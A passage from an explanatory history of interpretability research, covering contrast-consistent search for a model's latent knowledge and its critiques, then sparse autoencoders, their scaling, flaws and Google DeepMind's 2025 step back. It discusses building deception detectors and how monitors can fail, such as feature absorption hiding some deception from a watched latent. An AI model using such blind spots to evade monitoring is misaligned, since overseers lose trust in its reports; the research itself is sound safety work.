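| Asking the model, corrected for its bias towards one answer | 67.2% |
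| CCS | 71.2% |
| Principal component analysis on contrast pairs | 70.1% |
| Clustering on contrast pairs | 70.2% |
| Linear probe trained with correct answers | 83.7% |

CCS thus beat the better way of asking by four points, and its accuracy varied about half as much when the wording of the question changed. It fell about 12 points short of a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also found that a CCS probe trained on one dataset often worked on others. One trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly above the average for CCS probes trained and tested on the same data. This was the best evidence that CCS had found something more general than a quirk of one dataset.

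The key test of the claim about hidden knowledge put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9% when the researchers asked it directly, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result could mean that the model internally knew better than it answered. However, Burns and colleagues noted that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than from copying the mistakes. The misleading prefix had little effect on most of the other models, so the test revealed little about them. Burns and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not tested CCS on a model that was actively lying.

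Burns (2022) published a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, on the Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers publish and discuss work. He argued that methods without labels scale better than methods with them and might recover superhuman beliefs from a model's activations. He also conjectured that a future model would represent only a few truth-like features, so a little extra information would be enough to pick out the model's own beliefs. The open research group EleutherAI announced on its project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that it was building on CCS. Burns and colleagues presented the CCS paper as a poster at ICLR 2023, one of the main machine learning conferences.

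### Early doubts and the first experiments

R. Huben raised reservations on the forum within the month, in December 2022. Huben pointed out that 71% accuracy still means being wrong 29% of the time, and that a model told to answer like an expert might do better than the 67% that CCS had to beat. The more lasting objection was to Burns's conjecture that models have only a few truth-like features. Language models are good at role-play, so a model might represent hundreds of consistent viewpoints, and CCS could find any of them. Huben also suspected that normalising the "Yes" and "No" texts separately would not fully remove the difference between them. Burns answered by email that the method seemed to work in practice and did not find odd features of that kind. Huben accepted this, but a version of the worry returned a year later.

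Experiments followed in mid-March 2023, about three months after the CCS paper. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) reran CCS on UnifiedQA and on GPT-J, which had been trained only to predict the next word. Roger kept only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. He also warned that the code released with the CCS paper contained major bugs.

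Part of the claim held up. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as a separate probe for each, which supports the idea that CCS finds something the datasets share. Roger then scored untrained probes with random weights, and they averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. The evaluation rule partly explains this, because it swaps the answers of any probe that is right less than half the time, so a random probe that is right 25% of the time counts as 75%. Comparing CCS with a coin flip had therefore made it look better than it was, and Roger urged later researchers to use random probes as the baseline.

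The next experiment tested whether CCS had found a unique truth direction. Following an idea of Nora Belrose, Roger trained a CCS probe, then another that had to be at right angles to it, and so on for 20 rounds. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, it went from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second. Combinations of these directions often worked too, and there are about a million ways to choose which of the 20 to include. Picking out the right direction now seemed to require a good deal more than Burns's "little extra information".

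The probes also did badly on the loss they were trained to minimize. On test questions it was sometimes above 0.20, the loss from always guessing 0.4. (Roger's footnote on this baseline misprints the formula, with 2p² in place of 2p.) The probes had overfitted, and they often judged "yes" and "no" to be both right or both wrong. Their final answers were still mostly correct because they tended to be more confident in the right one, but their inconsistency is hard to reconcile with the idea that CCS succeeds by finding something that obeys the logic of truth. The CCS paper's opening figure, a histogram of the probe's probabilities on one dataset, had hidden the problem because it showed the training data without saying so.

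On GPT-J, adding "That's right!" after the answer sometimes cut CCS's accuracy sharply, though adding a full stop made no difference. A probe trained with labels was unaffected. Taking activations from eight layers earlier helped CCS. Roger speculated that this was because a model that only predicts the next word may discard information about truth by its last layer.

### What Burns accepted and what he disputed

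Burns replied in the comments that he agreed with most of the post. He accepted that random probes were a better baseline than a coin flip and that nobody knew whether the feature CCS finds corresponds to a model's beliefs. He doubted that current models had beliefs in any deep sense. He also admitted that the paper had not said that its opening figure used training data. He wrote that the conference version already had the correction and that the preprint would soon be updated. The preprint's caption now mentions the training split.

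Burns disagreed about how much better CCS was than random probes. Going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%, which he called a large improvement. He also didn't think a high test loss mattered much, because CCS needs no labels, so one can always train it on the questions one wants answered, and accuracy is what counts in the end.

The main dispute was over the 20 directions. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes can separate them and give the same answers. The 20 probes would then have found the same truth-like feature 20 times. Roger's own toy example in the same thread places every true statement at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate then classifies the statements perfectly, and all the coordinates agree even though their directions are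 at right angles to each other.

Roger's figures give Burns some support here. If one probe is right on 92% of questions and another on 91%, they must agree on at least 83% of them. But these are questions with known answers, on which a feature for "what is true" and a feature for "what most people think" would also agree almost everywhere. Finding out whether the 20 probes are the same feature would require comparing them on questions where the truth differs from what most people think, and neither Roger nor Burns did so in this exchange. Another of Roger's results also supported Burns. After Roger deleted one direction, the difference between the average true and the average false activation, the accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that the model did have a single truth-like feature, which CCS had not quite located but might find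 with a little more work.

### Did the new loss do any work?

In May 2023 Scott Emmons made a simpler criticism, which at least one reader later named as the main reason for losing interest. CCS combines contrast pairs with a loss that enforces consistency. Emmons kept hearing other researchers credit the loss, so he looked at what happens when you keep the pairs and drop the loss.

One alternative to CCS subtracts the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation for each pair, then applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. PCA is a standard tool that finds the direction along which data vary most. Using that direction as a classifier gave 97% of the accuracy of CCS, and a related clustering method gave 98%. Both figures are slightly higher in the table above, which follows the current version of the paper.

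Emmons found this without running any experiments, using numbers that Burns and colleagues had already published. They had presented the numbers as an encouraging sign that truth is such a prominent feature that even simple tools can find it. The same numbers also undermine the idea that the method works because of the logic of truth, but no one pressed that point in public for five months.

There is a complication, which Emmons's post includes and credits to Belrose. Let X be the score of a "Yes" text along some direction and Y the score of the matching "No" text. After normalisation both average zero, so the quantity that PCA maximises is

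variance of (X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY],

where E stands for the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore rewards much the same things as the CCS loss, by a different route. Its success is good evidence that nobody needed the new loss, and much weaker evidence that consistency is irrelevant.

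A forum post in August 2023 discussed a weakness that CCS and these simpler methods share on datasets with unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets. Suppose that a right text has the value 1 along the truth direction and a wrong text −1, and that "Yes" is right for 90% of questions. The "Yes" texts then average 0.8, and subtracting that average leaves the right ones at 0.2 and the wrong ones at −1.8. For nine questions in ten, the value is now so close to zero that a little noise can flip the answer. Anyone looking for rare lies would face this imbalance, and balancing the data requires already knowing the answers.

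### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Other researchers had also found problems with CCS by the end of 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann reported that it sometimes learns features unrelated to truth. Fry and colleagues improved its accuracy with a variant whose probabilities clustered around 0.5, which makes it hard to interpret them as a model's confidence. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues credited this earlier work and added proofs and controlled experiments.

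Their first theorem takes one line to prove. Let h be any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a probe outputs p+ = h and p− = 1 − h, the two outputs always add up to 1, which makes the probe consistent, and the smaller one is always 0, which makes it confident. The loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible, even though h can be unrelated to the truth of the answer.

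The second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any trained probe and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers and has the same loss. It replaces p+ with 1 − p+ and p− with 1 − p− on each question where the trained probe disagrees with the chosen answer. This holds for a slightly corrected version of the loss, since the original favours low probabilities for no good reason. For instance, flipping 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the original loss from 0.05 to 0.02.

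Farquhar and colleagues cautioned that their theorems show only that such probes exist in principle. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may never find them. The proofs do refute the argument that CCS must find knowledge because of what its loss rewards. If CCS does find knowledge, it is because of which features happen to be prominent in the activations, and that has to be tested by experiment.

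The experiments added distracting features to see whether the methods would pick them up. Most of the detailed results come from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Each method had 50 runs from different random starting points.

In the crudest version, the researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to 50%, which is chance. PCA and another clustering method sorted the texts by the inserted word instead. CCS detected the inserted word with 100% accuracy in a substantial number of runs, but not in others.

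In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. All the methods then predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review. On another model, which had further training to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledged that the probes might be detecting whether the word "positive" in Alice's statement matched the word at the end of the text, rather than her opinion.

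They then made the opinion harder to spot. In a topic-sorting task, the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except on texts about companies, which she got wrong on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answers on company texts and did well on all other topics. PCA and clustering were less affected. This is probably the most worrying result for anyone who wants to know what a model itself represents as true, though it is also the least clear-cut.

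One test, which added no distractor, used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. An ordinary prompt gave poor results, but accuracy rose when the prompt began with an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths. If the methods detected knowledge, the instruction shouldn't have mattered.

Finally, CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. Farquhar and colleagues inferred that the consistency condition contributes little, reasoning that PCA ignores it. The identity in Emmons's post shows that PCA does not entirely ignore it, so the inference is too strong. The distractor experiments, which provide most of the evidence against CCS, do not depend on this inference.

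### An objection that took sixteen days to settle

Farquhar and colleagues posted a discussion of the paper on the Alignment Forum on 18 December 2023. In the comments, the researcher Sam Marks wrote that the banana experiment looked impossible. Both texts in a contrast pair end in the same inserted word, so a probe that detects "Banana" should give them the same number, which breaks consistency. Its loss would be 2 on every banana pair and 1 on every shed pair, far worse than a constant guess, so it was unclear how training could have settled on it.

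Rohin Shah, one of the paper's co-authors, answered that the probes had learned a combination of two things, the inserted word and the label:

| Inserted word | Label | Probe for "Banana" | Probe for the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 1 | 1 |
| Banana | negative | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | positive | 0 | 0 |
| Shed | negative | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of "ends in Banana" and "has the negative label", which is 1 when exactly one of the two holds. The values in each pair are opposite, so the loss is 0. Averaging p+ and 1 − p− in step 5 cancels out the label and leaves a banana detector. The normalisation in step 3 doesn't prevent this, because it removes the label but not the XOR of the label and "ends in Banana".

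Stricter normalisation would not have been an easy fix either. The label "positive" is correct for a positive review and wrong for a negative one, so whether the label is correct is itself an XOR of the review's sentiment and the label. Normalisation that removed every such XOR would also remove the truth signal that contrast-consistent search was meant to find.

This explanation required the model to represent the combination in a form that a linear probe could read. Shah suggested that models often do this, even for unrelated features. Marks thought the idea absurd and ran experiments to refute it. He took statements about the locations of cities, put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of others, and included versions negated with "not". He trained linear probes on the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, to detect the XOR of "Alice" and "not". A linear probe with access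 only to the two separate features can reach about 75% accuracy on that task, but his probes reached nearly 100%. The advantage vanished in a copy of the model with shuffled weights, so it came from something the model had learned.

On 3 January 2024, sixteen days after the discussion went up, Marks (2024) reported the outcome in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*: "Rohin was right and I was wrong." He also saw how the original results could have arisen without any representation of truth. If small models represent such combinations, a probe can do well on film reviews by combining word-level cues, such as whether the review contains "great" and whether the label is "positive".

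### When did people stop believing in it?

The first public experiments against CCS appeared about three months after the original paper, and the original author accepted much of the criticism in the same comment thread. But many people outside that exchange had not heard the criticism or were not persuaded by it. When the DeepMind discussion appeared a year after the paper, a forum editor commented that people had frequently described CCS as one of the biggest recent advances in alignment research, and claimed to know dozens who had wanted to start work in this direction in the previous year or two. This is one person's impression, though the editor was well placed to form it.

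The DeepMind researchers had been enthusiastic about CCS and had spent a long time trying to turn it into a deception detector, which would compare what a model outputs with what it represents as true. In the forum discussion, five of them put more than 95% probability on CCS being unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment strategies, and about 70% on the same being true of consistency-based methods without labels in general. Asked why they had not tested newer models, one answered that, given the results so far, it wasn't worth the effort. They publicly changed course about a year after the claim, though they must have lost confidence earlier, since the experiments took time to run. Seven months later, in July 2024, the research organisation FAR.AI posted *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk in which Varma (2024) was still explaining the negative results to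 new listeners.

Two later reviewers looked back on how their own views had changed. On 15 January 2024, a reviewer of Burns's companion post called the paper's results somewhat overstated and wrote that, with hindsight, plain CCS did not look like a particularly promising way to get at a model's knowledge, but encouraged more work in the area. On 7 January 2025, a reviewer of Emmons's post wrote that the loss function "had some mystique" because it seemed to offer a way to specify a concept by writing down its logical properties. Emmons's post did the most to end that reviewer's hope. The reviewer thought lazier forms of the broader idea, that human concepts have simple directions, had lost favour, though no one had refuted it.

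These dates don't show when the reviewers changed their minds. The comments appeared on the schedule of the forum's yearly review, in which members judge posts from the year before last or so. The second reviewer describes the effect of a post that had been public for 20 months. Reviewers are also a small, motivated group, and people who had quietly moved on had little reason to write.

On this evidence, specialists who followed the forum had strong reasons for doubt within five months, and most of those who wrote publicly about CCS had turned against its original form within about thirteen months. The forum probably helped, because Roger, Burns, Marks and Shah could all reply under the posts they were arguing about.

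### What researchers kept

The critics wanted to keep the contrast pairs. Emmons said they were what excited him most about the original paper, and Farquhar and colleagues conceded that they might remain a useful interpretability tool. With labels, the pairs make good training data for an ordinary probe. But the claim that logical consistency could replace the labels had lost its support.

Some later researchers tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) builds on the criticism that normalisation in CCS removes only the most prominent difference between the two halves of a pair, and that the next most prominent need not be knowledge. As its title indicates, it normalises by cluster. The banana experiment shows why this could work. Subtracting the averages separately for the banana texts and the shed texts removes the combination of inserted word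 and label, because within each group that combination is the same for all "positive" texts and the same for all "negative" ones. The sentiment of the review varies within each group, so it remains. But the repair depends on the distractor forming visible clusters, and a character's beliefs may not do so if they mostly coincide with the truth.

Technical work on CCS also continued. In November 2025 researchers recast it as an eigenproblem, the kind of calculation that also underlies PCA. The solution to an eigenproblem does not depend on a random starting point, so this would fix one problem in the DeepMind experiments, where runs that differed only in their initial weights found different features. It would not identify which feature the solution represents. A polarity-aware version of CCS, which takes into account whether a sentence affirms or denies something, appeared at the AAAI conference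 in 2026.

The goal of doing without labels has fared better than CCS itself. In *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns and Marks, described a new algorithm for eliciting a pretrained model's abilities without human labels. They report that it is competitive with training on human labels for spotting common misconceptions, checking solutions to maths problems and judging helpfulness. This is a much stronger result on a harder comparison than that of CCS, which trailed its labelled counterpart by about 12 points. The stated aim is also more modest, as Wen and colleagues write of eliciting skills, while the 2022 paper set out to discover knowledge. People can still supply the answers for all three tasks, whereas Burns's original hope concerned questions they can't answer.

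## Why did confidence in sparse autoencoders rise so fast between 2022 and 2024?

Contrast-consistent search looked for one concept, truth, in a model's activations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) attracted researchers with a larger goal, finding all of a model's concepts without naming any in advance. The first forum post on the method mostly concerned artificial data, and about eighteen months later researchers had trained SAEs on GPT-4. The method came with a theory of why earlier approaches had failed, and anyone could browse and judge the examples it produced. But nobody had a good way to tell how well it worked, and the scores researchers used instead kept improving.

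### One neuron, many concepts

A language model's layers contain neurons, simple units that each contribute one number to an activation. Labeling each neuron by the texts that make it respond strongly is the obvious way to interpret a model, but it often fails because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text that no short label covers. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

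In 2022, researchers at Anthropic proposed that a model needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept its own combination of neurons. They called this superposition. The combinations overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at a time.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts. Concept A is the direction (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to both A and C, so it seems to have no single meaning. Suppose the model then produces the activation (3, 4). That could mean 5 units of C, or 3 units of A plus 4 of B, and we can't tell which from the activation alone. If concepts are rarely active, one active concept is a more likely explanation than two. Sparse autoencoders rely on this preference for few active concepts, which researchers in other fields had used since the 1990s under the name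 sparse coding.

### How an SAE works

Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, save the activations from one layer, and train an SAE on them. For each activation x, the SAE does the following:

1. The encoder computes one number for each latent: f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c). Training sets the values in E, b and c. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches many latents off.
2. The resulting list f is the sparse code. It is usually much longer than x, but most of its entries are zero.
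3. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the latents that are on: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a direction that the SAE has learned for latent i.
4. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the total latent activity. Each dᵢ has length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce this penalty by pairing tiny values of f with very long directions. In the two-neuron example, the penalty is 5λ using C and 7λ using A and B. Both rebuild the activation exactly, so training favours C.

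Researchers hope that directions which reconstruct activations with few active latents will also be concepts that people recognise. The loss doesn't measure this, so they check it afterwards by reading the texts that activate each latent. If λ is too low, many latents are active at once and each is hard to label. If it is too high, the SAE reconstructs activations badly. Researchers therefore often trained several SAEs with different values of λ and plotted reconstruction error against the number of active latents. A new design counted as better if it had lower error with the same number of active latents.

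### From artificial data to a one-layer model

In mid-December 2022, the same month as the CCS paper, the AI safety company Conjecture posted an interim report on the forum called *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. For its main experiment, Lee Sharkey and two co-authors made artificial activations by combining a few known directions at a time, from a set with twice as many directions as dimensions. To test the SAE, they found the learned direction most similar to each true direction and averaged the similarities. With a suitable λ, the SAE recovered the true directions almost completely, even when it had up to eight times as many latents as it needed. This slightly surprised them, since they had thought that an SAE might reconstruct activations well using the wrong directions.

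When Sharkey and his colleagues tried a sparse autoencoder on a small real language model, the results looked so different from those on toy data that they couldn't say whether they had trained it properly. They still gave a rough estimate that activations of 256 numbers might hold more than 100,000 concepts. Sharkey later regretted giving the estimate because he felt that many readers had made too much of it despite the warnings around it.

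Other researchers could test the idea with few resources. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication posted in June 2023, confirmed the result on artificial data and mentioned that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had done the same. Two teams then published results on real language models within weeks of each other.

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, for which they trained SAEs on two small open models. They scored interpretability automatically by having a language model describe a latent from texts that activated it, then use the description to predict how strongly the latent would respond to other texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The first five latents in one layer, in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.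 On average, latents scored far higher than single neurons, random directions and the directions from two standard statistical methods, but this lead shrank in later layers and had almost vanished by the last.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether latents affect behaviour. They gave the model sentences in which one person hands something to another, then edited its activations to make it name a different recipient. Editing latents brought the model equally close to the target behaviour in fewer steps than editing principal components. This is evidence that the model uses what SAEs find, though it comes from one simple task and a comparison with another way of splitting up activations.

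On 4 October 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported training SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and the team closely studied one with 4,096. One member of the team rated latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and any score above 8 counted as quite interpretable. In a separate test, a language model had to predict from a description which words a latent or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

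These results strongly support the claim that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, but they give much weaker support to the larger claim that SAEs recover the concepts a model actually uses. The two teams worked on different models, but they used the same basic method and drew text from the same collection, so a weakness in the method or the text could have affected both sets of results. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had picked their most detailed examples because these were easy to analyse, and they warned that findings from a one-layer model might not carry over to deeper ones.

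### Scaling up in 2024

Anthropic made a bolder claim in its announcement, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, than in the paper. It wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was, for the first time, "engineering rather than science". If that was right, the obvious next step was to train bigger SAEs on bigger models, which a large laboratory could do quickly.

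By early February 2024, Sharkey had reviewed his own report for the forum's yearly awards and predicted that SAEs would probably be a central method for the foreseeable future, which he joked was not very far. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic science on them. A later comment under the forum's post about *Towards Monosemanticity* ranked SAEs among the field's most important developments of the past year or so.

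Three releases in ten weeks showed that the method could scale:

| Release | Date | Model | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Scaling Monosemanticity* | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | up to 34 million latents |
| OpenAI, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* | June 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million latents |
| Google DeepMind, *Gemma Scope* | July 2024 | Gemma 2 | more than 400 separate SAEs |

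Anthropic's largest SAE had about 260 times as many latents as its largest from the previous October. The SAEs reconstructed at least 65% of the variance in the activations with fewer than 300 latents active at a time. The most famous latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers set this latent to ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. They also found latents related to deception, bias and dangerous content, which suggested that SAEs could be useful for safety, but they cautioned against reading much into the mere existence of such latents.

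OpenAI's paper focused more on measurement. OpenAI replaced the penalty on latent activity with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. Besides reconstruction, it measured whether SAEs contained concepts the researchers expected, how well short explanations predicted the latents, and how narrow the latents' effects were. These scores generally improved as SAEs grew. But when OpenAI ran GPT-4 on the rebuilt activations, the model performed like one trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power, so the SAE was losing much of what GPT-4 needed.

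Google DeepMind's SAE release covered every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and some layers of the largest. It included the standard scores for each SAE and let academics who couldn't afford to train their own use the method. The release was a large investment by a team that publicly stepped back from the method eight months later.

### Three hopes

In a 2025 exchange on X, which Marks copied to the forum, a member of the DeepMind team said the team had initially hoped that SAEs would reveal things nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and ideally break down the whole activation. The early results supported some of these hopes much more than others.

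The most ambitious hope was that SAEs would produce a complete list of a model's concepts. Some researchers wanted to use such a list to check that a model had no dangerous concepts or intentions, a plan known as "enumerative safety". Marks wrote that he hadn't fully realised how many people had been excited about SAEs for this reason. Early evidence already suggested that the lists might be incomplete. Anthropic found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

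The length of the list also depended on the SAE's size. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing files as text, in an SAE with 512 latents. They found three in an SAE with 4,096 latents and many more in one with 16,384. One of their larger SAEs had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. They called this feature splitting and suspected that bigger SAEs were approaching some ideal set of concepts. If so, a small SAE would still be a useful summary, but nobody could tell from its size how much it had left out.

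The second hope, that each latent would clearly represent one concept, was largely met when latents were strongly active. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the text that activated one of Bricken and colleagues' latents. That text was 98% Arabic when the latent was very active and 25% Arabic when it was barely active. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the latent might point in a slightly wrong direction. In March 2025, nearly a year and a half later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind still listed uninterpretable small activations among the flaws of SAEs.

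Discovery is a much less demanding use of the method, because a tool can reveal something unexpected without being complete or precise. For example, one of the three base64 latents responded mostly to letters and another to digits, but the third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to strings that decode into readable text. Nobody would have thought to train a probe for that. Marks expected little extra value from complete and highly accurate interpretability, and thought that rough interpretability should already be useful if it was ever going to be. He therefore had less reason to be disappointed than people who believed in a complete list.

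### Why better scores proved so little

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active latents, but neither guarantees that the latents match a model's concepts. Sharkey and his co-authors had seen this with artificial data, where an SAE with too low a sparsity penalty (λ) reconstructed the activations well but missed the true directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe a test with 128 known directions. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 latents on, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. Keeping more latents on normally reduces reconstruction error, so anyone who looked only at the error would probably have preferred the worse SAE.

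With real language models, researchers had to judge SAEs by their scores. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them, so they combined inspecting latents by hand, counting how often they fired, reconstruction error and artificial data. People can reasonably check a few hundred latents by hand, but that is a tiny fraction of 34 million, so researchers probably relied more on automatic scores as SAEs grew. Those scores also had problems. In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported broadly similar scores for trained models and models with random weights.

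Researchers also couldn't infer from an SAE's error what the SAE was good for. Bricken and colleagues reported that their main SAE preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions and their largest preserved 94.5%. The second number is clearly better, but users couldn't infer from either one whether the SAE would reveal a hidden goal or catch a harmful request. Zero error would have been informative, but nobody expected to reach it.

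In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how the team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs because they might offer an interpretable representation of any activation. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team felt it hadn't learned much about whether they did. It had applied SAEs to frontier models without anything breaking and had found designs with lower error, but it didn't know how to interpret the improvement. The team now thinks it made significant tactical errors and would have progressed much faster by testing SAEs on concrete tasks.

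The team made this judgement in hindsight, while explaining why it had changed direction, so it may understate how informative the earlier work was. But the record from the time is consistent with the judgement. The six months ended in early April 2024, and neither of the two goals the team published later that month was to find out whether SAEs helped with anything else.

### Flaws that researchers hoped to fix

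By early 2025 researchers had publicly described several flaws in SAEs, but no large team had announced a change of priorities because of them. A likely reason, given by Smith and colleagues, is that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. One early flaw that turned out to be fixable was that the penalty on latent activity makes SAEs underestimate how active a concept is. In the two-neuron example with λ = 1, the SAE minimises (5 − f)² + f, which gives f = 4.5 instead of the correct 5. Sharkey described this and three other problems in his early 2024 review, and wrote that he and his collaborators were working on all of them. Within months, other teams had published designs that reduced the underestimation, including TopK and a DeepMind design that decides separately whether a latent is on and how strongly.

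In March 2024, researchers began reporting flaws that were harder to fix. One forum post tested SAEs on a network trained on the board game Othello, where researchers can check the results against the known state of the board. The SAEs found only 9 of the 180 features that describe it. At the end of the month, *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* reported that replacing a language model's activation with the SAE's version changed its next-word predictions much more than replacing it with a random point equally far from the original. The distance between the original and rebuilt activations therefore understated the damage. Larger SAEs pick up some of the concepts that smaller ones miss, but the DeepMind team wrote in December 2025 that the error showed no signs of going away.

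In September 2024 David Chanin and colleagues described feature absorption, in which a specialised latent takes over part of a general one. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The two concepts are directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Using both latents on "short" incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. The SAE can rebuild the same activation with a single "short" latent that points along both directions, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours switching off the general latent on "short". Limiting the number of active latents creates the same incentive, since the SAE then needs only one latent instead of two.

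Absorption is a serious problem for monitoring. A latent that appears to detect deception might not activate on one kind of deception because a more specialised latent has absorbed it, so someone watching only the general latent would miss that deception. Smith and colleagues thought a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, had made substantial progress on absorption, which was another reason to see the flaws as temporary.

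In January 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents when only their random starting values differ. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on one component of the open model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of latents appeared in both runs. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues had found more agreement between two separately trained one-layer models. The median latent in one had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons, and they took this as a sign that latents aren't specific to individual models. Both results can be true, because half the latents in the 2023 study matched less well than the median, and the later SAEs were about 32 times larger. But if two runs on the same model produce mostly different latents, neither run can be a complete list of the model's concepts, even if both contain useful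 ones.

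## What led Google DeepMind's team to step back from sparse autoencoders in March 2025?

The flaws in SAEs had not made any large team change its plans. That happened after researchers compared SAEs with simpler methods on downstream tasks and usually found that the simpler methods worked better. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) announced on 26 March that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would put less work into SAEs. The team based the decision on its own experiment and on parallel projects, chiefly by Farrell and colleagues on unlearning, Wu and colleagues on steering, and Kantamneni and colleagues on probing.

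Members of the DeepMind team worked on two of those three projects. Arthur Conmy co-wrote the unlearning paper, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote the probing paper. Much of the negative evidence about SAEs therefore came from people who had good reason to want them to work, so hostility is unlikely to explain it.

### Unlearning and steering

Unlearning means removing some knowledge from a trained model, such as how to make a biological weapon, without harming the rest. SAEs seemed well suited to this because researchers could hold any latents that respond to the dangerous topic at a fixed value whenever the model runs. Farrell and colleagues tried this in 2024 with knowledge about bioweapons, and Kantamneni and colleagues describe the method as less effective than the baselines. SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, later adopted the set-up, which gave researchers a way to check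 whether newer SAEs do better.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, as Anthropic did when it turned up the Golden Gate Bridge latent. An SAE provides many labelled directions to choose from. Another way to get a steering vector, which takes much less compute, is to average the activations of texts that have some property and subtract the average for texts that lack it. A commenter under the DeepMind post recalled a 2023 project in which this method had worked well for both steering and classifying. The result was one figure in a longer paper, and the commenter thought in hindsight that it should have received more attention. The project did not test SAEs because they were only just appearing then.

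Smith and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues for negative results on steering. Of the three outside findings, this one may be the least settled. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines when a pipeline selects which latents to use. If that is right, part of the problem in 2025 was how people picked latents, which is a fixable flaw.

### One hundred and thirteen datasets

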